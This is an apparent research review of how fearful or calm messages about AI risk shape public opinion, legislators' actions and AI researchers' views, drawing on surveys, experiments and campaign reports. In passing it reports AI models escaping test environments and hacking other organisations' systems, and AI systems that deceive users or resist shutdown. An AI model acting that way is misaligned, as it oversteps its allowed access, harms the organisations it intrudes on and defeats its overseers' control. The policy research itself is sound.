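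The drop in confidence in testing could matter for policy because many AI bills rely on tests. A reader who concludes that AI is dangerous and that nobody can test it properly might reject a useful testing law. But Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their earlier ones, and they asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so some of the drop may come from the change in questions.

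*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who is MIRI's president and wrote its essay on courage, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. 89 of the roughly 180 people present completed matching surveys before and after the event.

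The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question without the assumption about companies.

People who knew little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 newcomers, who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The two groups had given similar estimates before the event, but the newcomers' were higher afterwards. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates.

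Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence to mean that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about the subject. But people can become more confident in a mistaken belief. The newcomers may have had the most to learn, or they may have been least able to spot a weak argument, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations. The survey also had no control group, and most of the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

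None of these studies could check whether people's beliefs became more accurate, because nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. Researchers could instead test whether people understood the arguments better or could name the strongest objection to their new view.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics say that extinction warnings divert attention from harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. If the critics are right, frightening messages about the future could make policy worse even if the danger is real.

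Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments partly to test this claim. They asked people how capable AI was of causing present harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. If extinction headlines distracted people, these ratings should have fallen. The differences from the control group were:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
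|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall in perceived impact fits the distraction claim, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. People still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. This conclusion is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the mixed results better.

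The experiments tested whether individuals stop worrying about one danger when they read about another. A person can worry about both at once, but a legislative committee that devotes its only AI hearing to extinction has no hearing left for biased hiring software. Newspapers have limited space, and research funders have limited money. Researchers would need to study agendas, budgets and news coverage to find out whether extinction warnings crowd out other subjects in these institutions.

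### Support for policies

Johanna Roniger compared fearful and hopeful messages about AI risk in a master's study at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One described only the risks, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

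The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% of people called the risk "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. If the four groups were equal in size, those percentages represent about 6 and 27 people. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which may have limited its effect.

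Roniger then asked about two policies, a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines and a six-month pause on some AI development. She also asked whether people planned to read or talk more about the subject.

| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What went with higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Frightening article had the largest effect | Fear, and finding the article credible |
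| Support for a regulator | All three raised it, with no significant difference between them | Fear, finding the article credible, and believing regulation would work |
| Support for a pause | Frightening article had the largest effect | More fear and less hope |
| Plans to learn or talk more | Frightening and hopeful articles both raised them slightly | Fear or hope |

The hopeful article produced the highest average support for a regulator, although its lead could easily be due to chance. Roniger linked its success partly to readers' belief that regulation would work, as efficacy theory predicts. But she did not randomly assign that belief. People who already liked regulation may have been more inclined to say it would work.

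She asks readers to treat the results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to write it. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, struggled to choose the right statistical analyses and lacked time for a better discussion of the results. A commenter also pointed out that she used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

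A larger American experiment in May 2024 also found a gap between concern and support for policy. About 3,000 people each read a mock news article about AI's risks, one about its benefits, or only a short definition of AI. The risk article covered nearer-term issues such as jobs, surveillance and children's writing skills. It lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 on a seven-point scale, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. It also slightly reduced their belief that science solves more problems than it creates. The benefit article raised expectations by 0.40 and had no significant effect on views about regulation.

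The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skip, so the people left in the other groups may have been slightly more attentive. This difference is unlikely to explain why the risk article affected expectations so much more than views on regulation. A more likely reason is that many Americans already want AI rules, which leaves less room for an article to persuade them. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (June 2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters favoured measures to make AI deployment safe over either a complete ban or leaving companies alone.

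People may also support such measures without believing in catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that tested reactions to scripts about AI risk. In the July groups, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies in the final script included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis.

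The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to make catastrophe plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then took future catastrophe much more seriously, and many were horrified.

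This is encouraging for people who want alarm to improve judgement, because an incident that anyone can investigate is better evidence than a chief executive's opinion. But Engagious published no figures on the size of the change. It also altered other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the incident may not explain all of the difference.

People's views of a policy matter as well as their views of the danger. Some liberals in the August groups doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government would enforce them competently. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. Lundgren and Tallberg found in seven countries that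 people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred rules that put safety before innovation. Neither team tested the effect of changing people's beliefs about risk, so these results do not show that a frightening message would change support for a policy.

### Willingness to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings people thought would move them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set.

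Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranks fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The authors work in campaigning and advocacy. Two are from the Seismic Foundation, one is from the campaign agency Blue State and one is from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They argue for building a public movement around everyday harms, so the results support a strategy they favour. This is a reason to repeat the test independently, though it does not explain the participants' choices.

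Asking people to choose between messages also reveals less than comparing each message with a control group, because a message can come last of six and still make people more willing to act than no message would. The test did not compare frightening messages with calm ones either. Warnings about losing a job or a child can be very frightening, and for these two themes the messages that stressed risk did better than those that appealed to consensus. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about extinction, although both concern mass death. Extinction may have put people off because it seemed abstract rather than because it was frightening.

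Trippenbach and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people avoid reminders of their own death, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. They also suggest that people struggle to imagine exponential growth and to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

A British trial produced a similar result for extinction but a different one for jobs. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.

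The essay reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This fits Lerner and Keltner's account, in which angry people feel more able to influence events than frightened people. But people who were already politically active may be quicker to get angry. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of action than a stated intention, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it cannot show which message persuaded people to sign.

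These results seem to conflict with Roniger's, in which the frightening article about catastrophe increased support for a pause, but the participants had different tasks. Roniger's only had to say whether they supported a policy, and her control group read no article about AI risk. Trippenbach's had to choose between warnings and imagine making an effort. An extinction warning could plausibly raise support for a pause and still be a poor way to recruit petitioners.

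Campaigners who choose the most mobilising message may end up with a measure that does little about the danger they fear. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They warn that it could lead only to age limits or parental controls. Parents might be right to want those controls, but the measure's r for extinction, as used in the earlier worked example, would be close to zero.

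### Race framing

Fear of China can affect AI policy too, but few experiments have tested it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early one, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. They published it in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. Three groups then read one of these messages:

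- **Stay ahead.** A senior National Security Council official said the US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- **Danger of war.** Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- **Common humanity.** The same warning of war appeared with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated how much they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI, even at the risk of worsening the race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant losing some advantages. The call to stay ahead had little effect on either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, but did not significantly increase support for cooperation.

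Musk's warning may have worked because it made people see a conflict between the two policies. Participants generally saw little conflict, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). But the Hawking message also warned of catastrophic war and had no clear effect, so the result for Musk's message could be due to chance or to Musk himself. Even the control group read about an arms race, so the experiment could not show what happens when people hear about a race for the first time.

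Newer polls suggest that Americans want both to lead in AI and to make it safe. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. Pew Research Center (2026) asked a different question in June 2026 and found less support, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats saying it was important for the US to be the AI leader.

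Polls that ask people to choose between AI safety and beating China usually find more support for safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reported that most of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans agreed than disagreed. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported that safeguards were also the more popular goal in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on how companies use AI.

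Lundgren and Tallberg tested the choice between safety and innovation more carefully. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary AI rules whose features varied at random. People chose rules aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than rules aimed at innovation, though the difference was not statistically significant in China. People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules.

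These results cast doubt on the idea that the public wants to win an AI race at any cost, but they do not show how voters would react to months of speeches about Chinese AI weapons. A poll question that mentions China once, in neutral language, is a much weaker form of race framing than Vance's talk of Americans becoming "enslaved".

### After the survey ends

Nearly all of these studies measured people's views within minutes of a single message. A recent experiment on another subject shows that this can be misleading. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested whether chatbots could change people's opinions on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A single conversation during a survey moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations in the intended direction. When chatbots slipped the subject into conversations over eight weeks,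 support changed by an estimated 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero.

Besides being shorter, the survey had the chatbot argue openly, while in the longer test it hid its purpose and people were busy with other things. Ordinary political messages also have to compete for attention, so the longer test may be closer to what happens when a voter half-hears a warning about AI on the news. A warning that dominates the news for weeks could have a larger effect than either test suggests.

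Researchers studying AI warnings could also measure people's actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, and measures real actions such as donations as well as opinions. Researchers could also contact participants again after a month, when some would have heard the industry's reply.

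Experiments could also test decision quality directly. Participants could read either an alarming or a calm account of the same evidence, then choose between three AI bills with stated costs and effects. One bill might be cheap but almost useless, another expensive but effective, and the third might promise complete safety without evidence. If alarmed readers chose the third bill more often, fear would have made their judgement worse, even if it also made them more eager to write to Congress.

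## Evidence from lawmakers and officials

Legislators may respond to a frightening message differently from voters. Lobbyists may rebut the message, staff may check it, and a legislator who backs a bad bill can lose her seat. But legislators are busy and strongly partisan, and few know much about AI. Researchers have studied legislators far less than they have studied the public, partly because few politicians answer surveys.

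### What gets a legislator's attention

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct a research group on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. The researchers randomly varied whether the email contained a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or (for the control group) basic background on the think tank. Each of these had one version that emphasised economic and international competition and one that emphasised ethics, making six versions. One story was about growing competition between the US and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

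Schiff and Schiff counted how many offices clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. According to the abstract of their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, compared with the control emails. (Their summary for a London School of Economics blog gives 30% for stories.) They concluded that stories work about as well as expert information. Legislators were equally interested in competition and ethics, regardless of party.

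These are relative increases, so if 3% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would mean about 4% of those who received a story engaged. Also, a click shows only that a message drew attention. The researchers did not measure whether anyone learned from the webinar or voted differently.

The stories were not pure fear appeals either. Competition with China may worry a legislator, and a wrongful arrest may make her angry, but neither story warned of mass death. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a threat from the effect of a good story. It does suggest that a striking message can lead legislators to evidence, since the emails with stories invited them to the same webinar as the other emails.

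Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, as did legislators in states with little experience with AI policy. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most but are harder to reach.

### Whether officials follow the evidence

Attention improves a decision only if officials then use what they read. Nathan Lee (2022), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, presented US state and local policymakers with established expert findings on several policy debates. Some findings suited Democrats and others Republicans. The policymakers' views moved towards the evidence whichever party it suited.

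However, *How The Emotions of Politicians Explain their Representative Behavior* (Sevenans, 2025) cites several other experiments that found the same biases in politicians as in everyone else. One of these biases is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence partly by whether it supports what they already think.

Lee's result is also hard to apply to extinction warnings because he used findings that experts had settled. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so a legislator who wants to follow the experts must first choose which ones, and a frightening speaker might influence that choice.

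Officials who accept the evidence may still not act on it. Pereira and colleagues (2024) describe two reasons politicians delay action on climate change. They may underestimate how many of their voters support it, and the benefits often arrive after their careers have ended. Alarm about AI could help with the first problem if it gets voters to write to their representatives. It might help with the second if people expect an AI catastrophe within a few years, but politicians may still get no credit for preventing a disaster, because nobody sees it happen.

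### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and public concern about AI rose. Officials' answers changed as follows:

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
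|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's effect on the US up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's effect on the US up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Officials became more supportive of regulation in general, but their support for specific policies, such as stronger antitrust rules or a tax on robots, did not change significantly. Alarm could have this effect, since people can be alarmed without having a particular remedy in mind. However, each official answered only five of the 15 questions about specific policies, so the survey could have missed modest changes.

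The evidence on what officials expected from AI is less clear. In their main analysis, which counted "don't know" as a neutral answer, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in expectations for 2025 to 2050 on subjects such as jobs, surveillance and war. When they instead estimated how people who answered "don't know" would have responded, officials in 2023 expected fewer benefits than those in 2022, and more harm beyond their own communities.

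The two surveys cannot show what caused these changes. Officials heard more warnings about AI in 2023, but many had probably also tried ChatGPT, which gave them new evidence of what AI could do. The researchers also questioned different people each year, so they could not track how any individual's views changed. The answers had few immediate consequences. More than half of the officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel well enough informed to make them.

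Hatz and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They asked some officials, chosen at random, to think about children born in their community that day, some of whom might still be alive in 2100. All officials then rated AI's effect on the country up to that year on a five-point scale. Officials given this prompt were 0.12 points more optimistic, a difference not distinguishable from zero (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27). The prompt mentioned no danger, so the experiment tested whether thinking about the distant future changes officials' views, not whether fear does.

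### When shared worry becomes a party dispute

Both parties may worry about AI and still disagree about what to do. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They found that 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Overall, 65% said it was better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

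The parties differed over methods. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted lighter oversight or self-regulation by industry. Support for giving government more staff and expertise on AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. Fewer than 2% of the offices that received the survey answered it, so offices with an interest in AI may be overrepresented.

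Jacobson and colleagues then examined how three states had passed laws on AI:

| Proposal | Main problem debated | What it required | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias at first, then secrecy | Public access to information about the software | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of video interviews | Privacy and transparency | Telling job applicants and getting their consent | Both parties |
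| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the 2019 law | Racial bias | Some employers to report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Insurers to test their systems and report the results | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several risks, including discrimination | A pause on purchases by police and public schools | Both parties |

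In Idaho, the bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. This specific complaint divided the parties. When opponents objected, supporters dropped the requirement and stressed instead that nobody could see how the "black box" software worked. Both parties shared this vaguer worry, and the legislature passed the rest of the bill unanimously.

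Expert witnesses may have helped Colorado's facial recognition bill. Six academics gave evidence on it, all in favour, while none gave evidence on the insurance bill. In the survey, both parties were about equally willing to consult academics on specific AI questions. But the two bills also faced different opponents, so the academics may not explain the difference in votes.

These cases suggest that campaigners face a trade-off between broad appeal and specific rules. Extinction is not associated with one party, as racial justice is, so a general warning about it might appeal to both. But a law must specify who has to do what, and the parties may stop agreeing at that point. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that vagueness can help get regulation started, but accept that it may make a law harder to implement. In the debate over hiring software, an Illinois Democrat worried that a rule requiring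 only notice would give employers cover to use AI without reducing discrimination. In terms of the earlier worked example, that rule would be a symbolic measure with a low r.

The researchers studied only proposals that passed, none of which concerned extinction. They also found that cooperation between the parties has since become harder as lobbying has grown more coordinated and legislators have turned to stronger measures.

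### Briefing British politicians on extinction

The most detailed accounts of how lawmakers react to extinction warnings come from ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI was reporting on its own briefings, and nobody compared the politicians it briefed with a control group.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), a ControlAI policy adviser, describes her meetings with members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She asked them to support a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which cites experts' warnings about extinction and describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security. About one in three agreed.

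Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that more than 100 politicians had backed the statement by February 2026. Several MPs and staff had told ControlAI at the start that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". That prediction was wrong, which weakens the claim that such warnings always cost campaigners their credibility. But politicians who found the warning absurd may have ignored the invitation to meet. García Martínez also notes that politicians are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she relies on signatures and other public acts instead of compliments.

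Her briefings combined fear with other means of persuasion. She thought politicians would not take her word for the danger, so she showed them the names of famous scientists and company heads who had signed an earlier warning. She also brought polls and newspaper articles, and compared AI with bridges and medicines, which companies must show to be safe. Any of these might have persuaded people without the talk of extinction.

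The briefings probably taught some politicians useful facts. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. Many were surprised to learn that AI systems that deceive their users or resist being switched off weren't programmed to do so. Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that they were glad to hear about the risks. A one-sided briefing can leave a politician better informed if she has heard only the other side, but she can't judge from it how strong the industry's reply would be.

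Some reactions resembled those that Witte's model predicts. One politician interrupted a briefing to ask what he or she could do, and pointed out that a person could go home "very aware and still not know what to do". García Martínez now mentions practical steps earlier in her meetings. Others were defeatist, asking how Parliament could control powerful AI when it had failed to get videos of suicides removed from the internet. Another politician was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. This confidence may have been a way to avoid worrying, or a mistaken view of how boards work.

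Support also spread from one politician to another. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and others found it easier to join once they saw that people they trusted were involved. García Martínez regards this as a sign of success, but it could also be one of Kuran and Sunstein's cascades, in which case some of the 100 signers joined because their colleagues had, without assessing the risk independently.

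lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. By May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters, and nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Others signed by email or before their meeting had begun, so they did not need the briefing to persuade them. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, whose staff could comment on their draft.

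They rank ControlAI among the fastest campaigns they found. It gained about 94 supporters a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign they consider ControlAI's closest equivalent. But Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, which had far more staff and an easier request, gained about 118 MPs' signatures a year from 2005, and Parliament passed the law. The number of signatures therefore depends on a campaign's request and resources, as well as on how alarming its message is.

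ControlAI's statement also leaves the choice of policy open, since politicians who signed it called for binding regulation but did not thereby agree to the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. Some supporters have since made more specific proposals. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. One of them, Alex Sobel, also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, although Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type rarely become law. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described growing support for such recognition among politicians in London.

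The shutdown power is the proposal for which decision quality is easiest to judge. MPs can ask what would count as an emergency, how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do and whether the order would arrive in time. The campaign has given MPs an opportunity to discuss these questions, but the number of signatures does not show whether they will do so carefully.

### Experiments on politicians' emotions

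Political scientists have rarely measured how politicians feel. *Elites are people, too* (Arceneaux, Dunaway and Soroka, 2018) reports a study of 173 state legislators and staff members recruited at a conference in 2016. Participants looked at pictures of a basket and a spoon, then a lunging snake and a barking guard dog, while sensors on their fingers measured how much more they sweated at the threatening pictures. Participants also said what share of their state's budget they would give to various services.

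People who reacted more strongly to the threats preferred to spend more on counter-terrorism relative to help for the poor. The gap between the least and most sensitive participants was about 30 percentage points, and party loyalty did not explain it. But this analysis covered only 102 people, and a broader comparison of six kinds of spending showed no clear link with sensitivity. The researchers focused on terrorism and welfare because they thought these were most closely connected to threat, but choosing a narrower comparison after an unclear result makes a chance finding more likely.

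Arceneaux and colleagues measured how sensitive people already were and did not make anyone more afraid before asking about the budget. Their results therefore suggest that some legislators may respond more strongly than others to the same warning about AI, but not that a warning would change their spending. The answers also do not show whose budget was better, which is partly a matter of values.

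An earlier experiment in Iceland did induce a feeling of threat, and Arceneaux and colleagues report that centre-right politicians and other members of the political elite expressed more conservative opinions when they felt threatened. Evidence from other groups is mixed. *State anxiety by itself does not change political attitudes* notes that some studies have linked sensitivity to threat with conservative views while others have not. In its experiment, the threat of an electric shock made people anxious but did not change their politics. Even if the Icelandic result applies to AI, its effect on policy is hard to predict, because a conservative might respond by wanting tighter security or by opposing new regulation.

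Sevenans calls the role of politicians' emotions "almost entirely untapped" by researchers. She had reason to stress the gap because she was applying for a grant to study the subject, but she names only two notable exceptions, one of them by Arceneaux and colleagues.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned policymakers to receive alarming or calm messages about AI and then measured the quality of their decisions. Schiff and Schiff came closest with their emails, but they did not design their stories to compare alarm with calm, and they measured only engagement.

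Sevenans plans experiments with at least 700 politicians in Belgium and Switzerland in 2027 and 2029. She will show them realistic situations, such as a news report about public opinion, while recording their facial expressions and how much they sweat. She wants to know whether emotions make politicians ruder or more responsive to voters, not whether emotions affect how well they decide. But 78% of the politicians invited to her earlier studies took part, so it should be possible to recruit enough politicians. Researchers could also give them the test of decision quality suggested earlier for the public.

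## Evidence from AI researchers and engineers

Legislators can set rules for AI, but the people who build it decide day to day what to train, how long to test it and whether to report a fault. When they hear that their work could kill everyone, they may become more careful or dismiss the warning. They may also build faster, hoping that someone careful succeeds before someone reckless does.

### Calls for caution

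In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI systems that could take over AI research. They wrote that such systems might soon improve faster than people could understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of improvement. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

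The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. They explained that each company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This is a fairly careful response to a frightening prospect, since it preserves the option of slowing down and recognises the main obstacle to doing so. But signing a statement takes little effort and doesn't oblige anyone to delay a product. The signatories may also have been reacting to their own work rather than to anyone's warnings. One of them, who had spent a decade in the field, described being surprised every few months by how fast the technology advances.

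Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may have seen better evidence, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies. The researchers also disagreed about remedies, and some explained why particular measures might do more harm than the problem.

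Support for caution may now be common among AI researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. By then they had heard Coxon's warning, and company leaders such as Amodei had called for a slower pace. They had also learned that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The survey cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents.

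### How many researchers fear extinction

Researchers appear much more worried in some earlier surveys than in others, largely because the surveys' questions differed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of existential risk was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note, so some researchers must have given much higher figures.

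O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, did not ask for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers, and they analysed answers from 4,260 of them. They believe this is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the researchers sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, which included:

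| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Most respondents (87%) also thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater.

The 97% of researchers who gave other answers do not necessarily dismiss extinction. Someone could put its probability at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already causing harm. The categories also depend on judgement. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. She found that about the same share named existential risk in universities and industry.

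The respondents to both surveys may have been unrepresentative. Grace's team invited about 20,000 people, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined because he thought the questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. If many other sceptics did the same, the survey overstated researchers' concern. O'Donovan's team avoided that problem by asking an open question, but the answers they analysed came from only about 4% of the people they emailed. Their survey is also more than two years old and predates the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

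### What persuades them

For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductory texts and talks on AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked, agreed with and learned from them. The researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical essays. Several disliked "an emphasis on fears" and wanted empirical evidence instead of speculation.

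This looks like evidence for a calmer tone, but the texts also differed in what they claimed. The favourite, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, said little about extinction. Commenters on the study pointed out that such a text is easier to agree with, so the researchers may have disliked the claim about extinction rather than the tone. Gates and Burns also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The study had 28 participants and used material from before the current generation of AI, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

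In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, and found two broad outlooks. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, while others expected advanced AI to act as an agent that people might not be able to control. Although 43% thought people generally overstated catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

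The least worried experts tended to know the least about safety research. "Scalable oversight" means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among experts who knew the concept well, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. However, people who already worry about AI have more reason to study its safety. The sample also included safety researchers from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, who would naturally be both well informed and worried.

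Field then ran a small experiment. Each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- an explanation of the danger by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook
- an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction

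Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no clear effect of any text. The vivid account changed experts' views no more than the WIRED article did. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. A test of that size could easily miss an effect size of 0.3, the average for frightening health messages, so the result is evidence only against a large effect.

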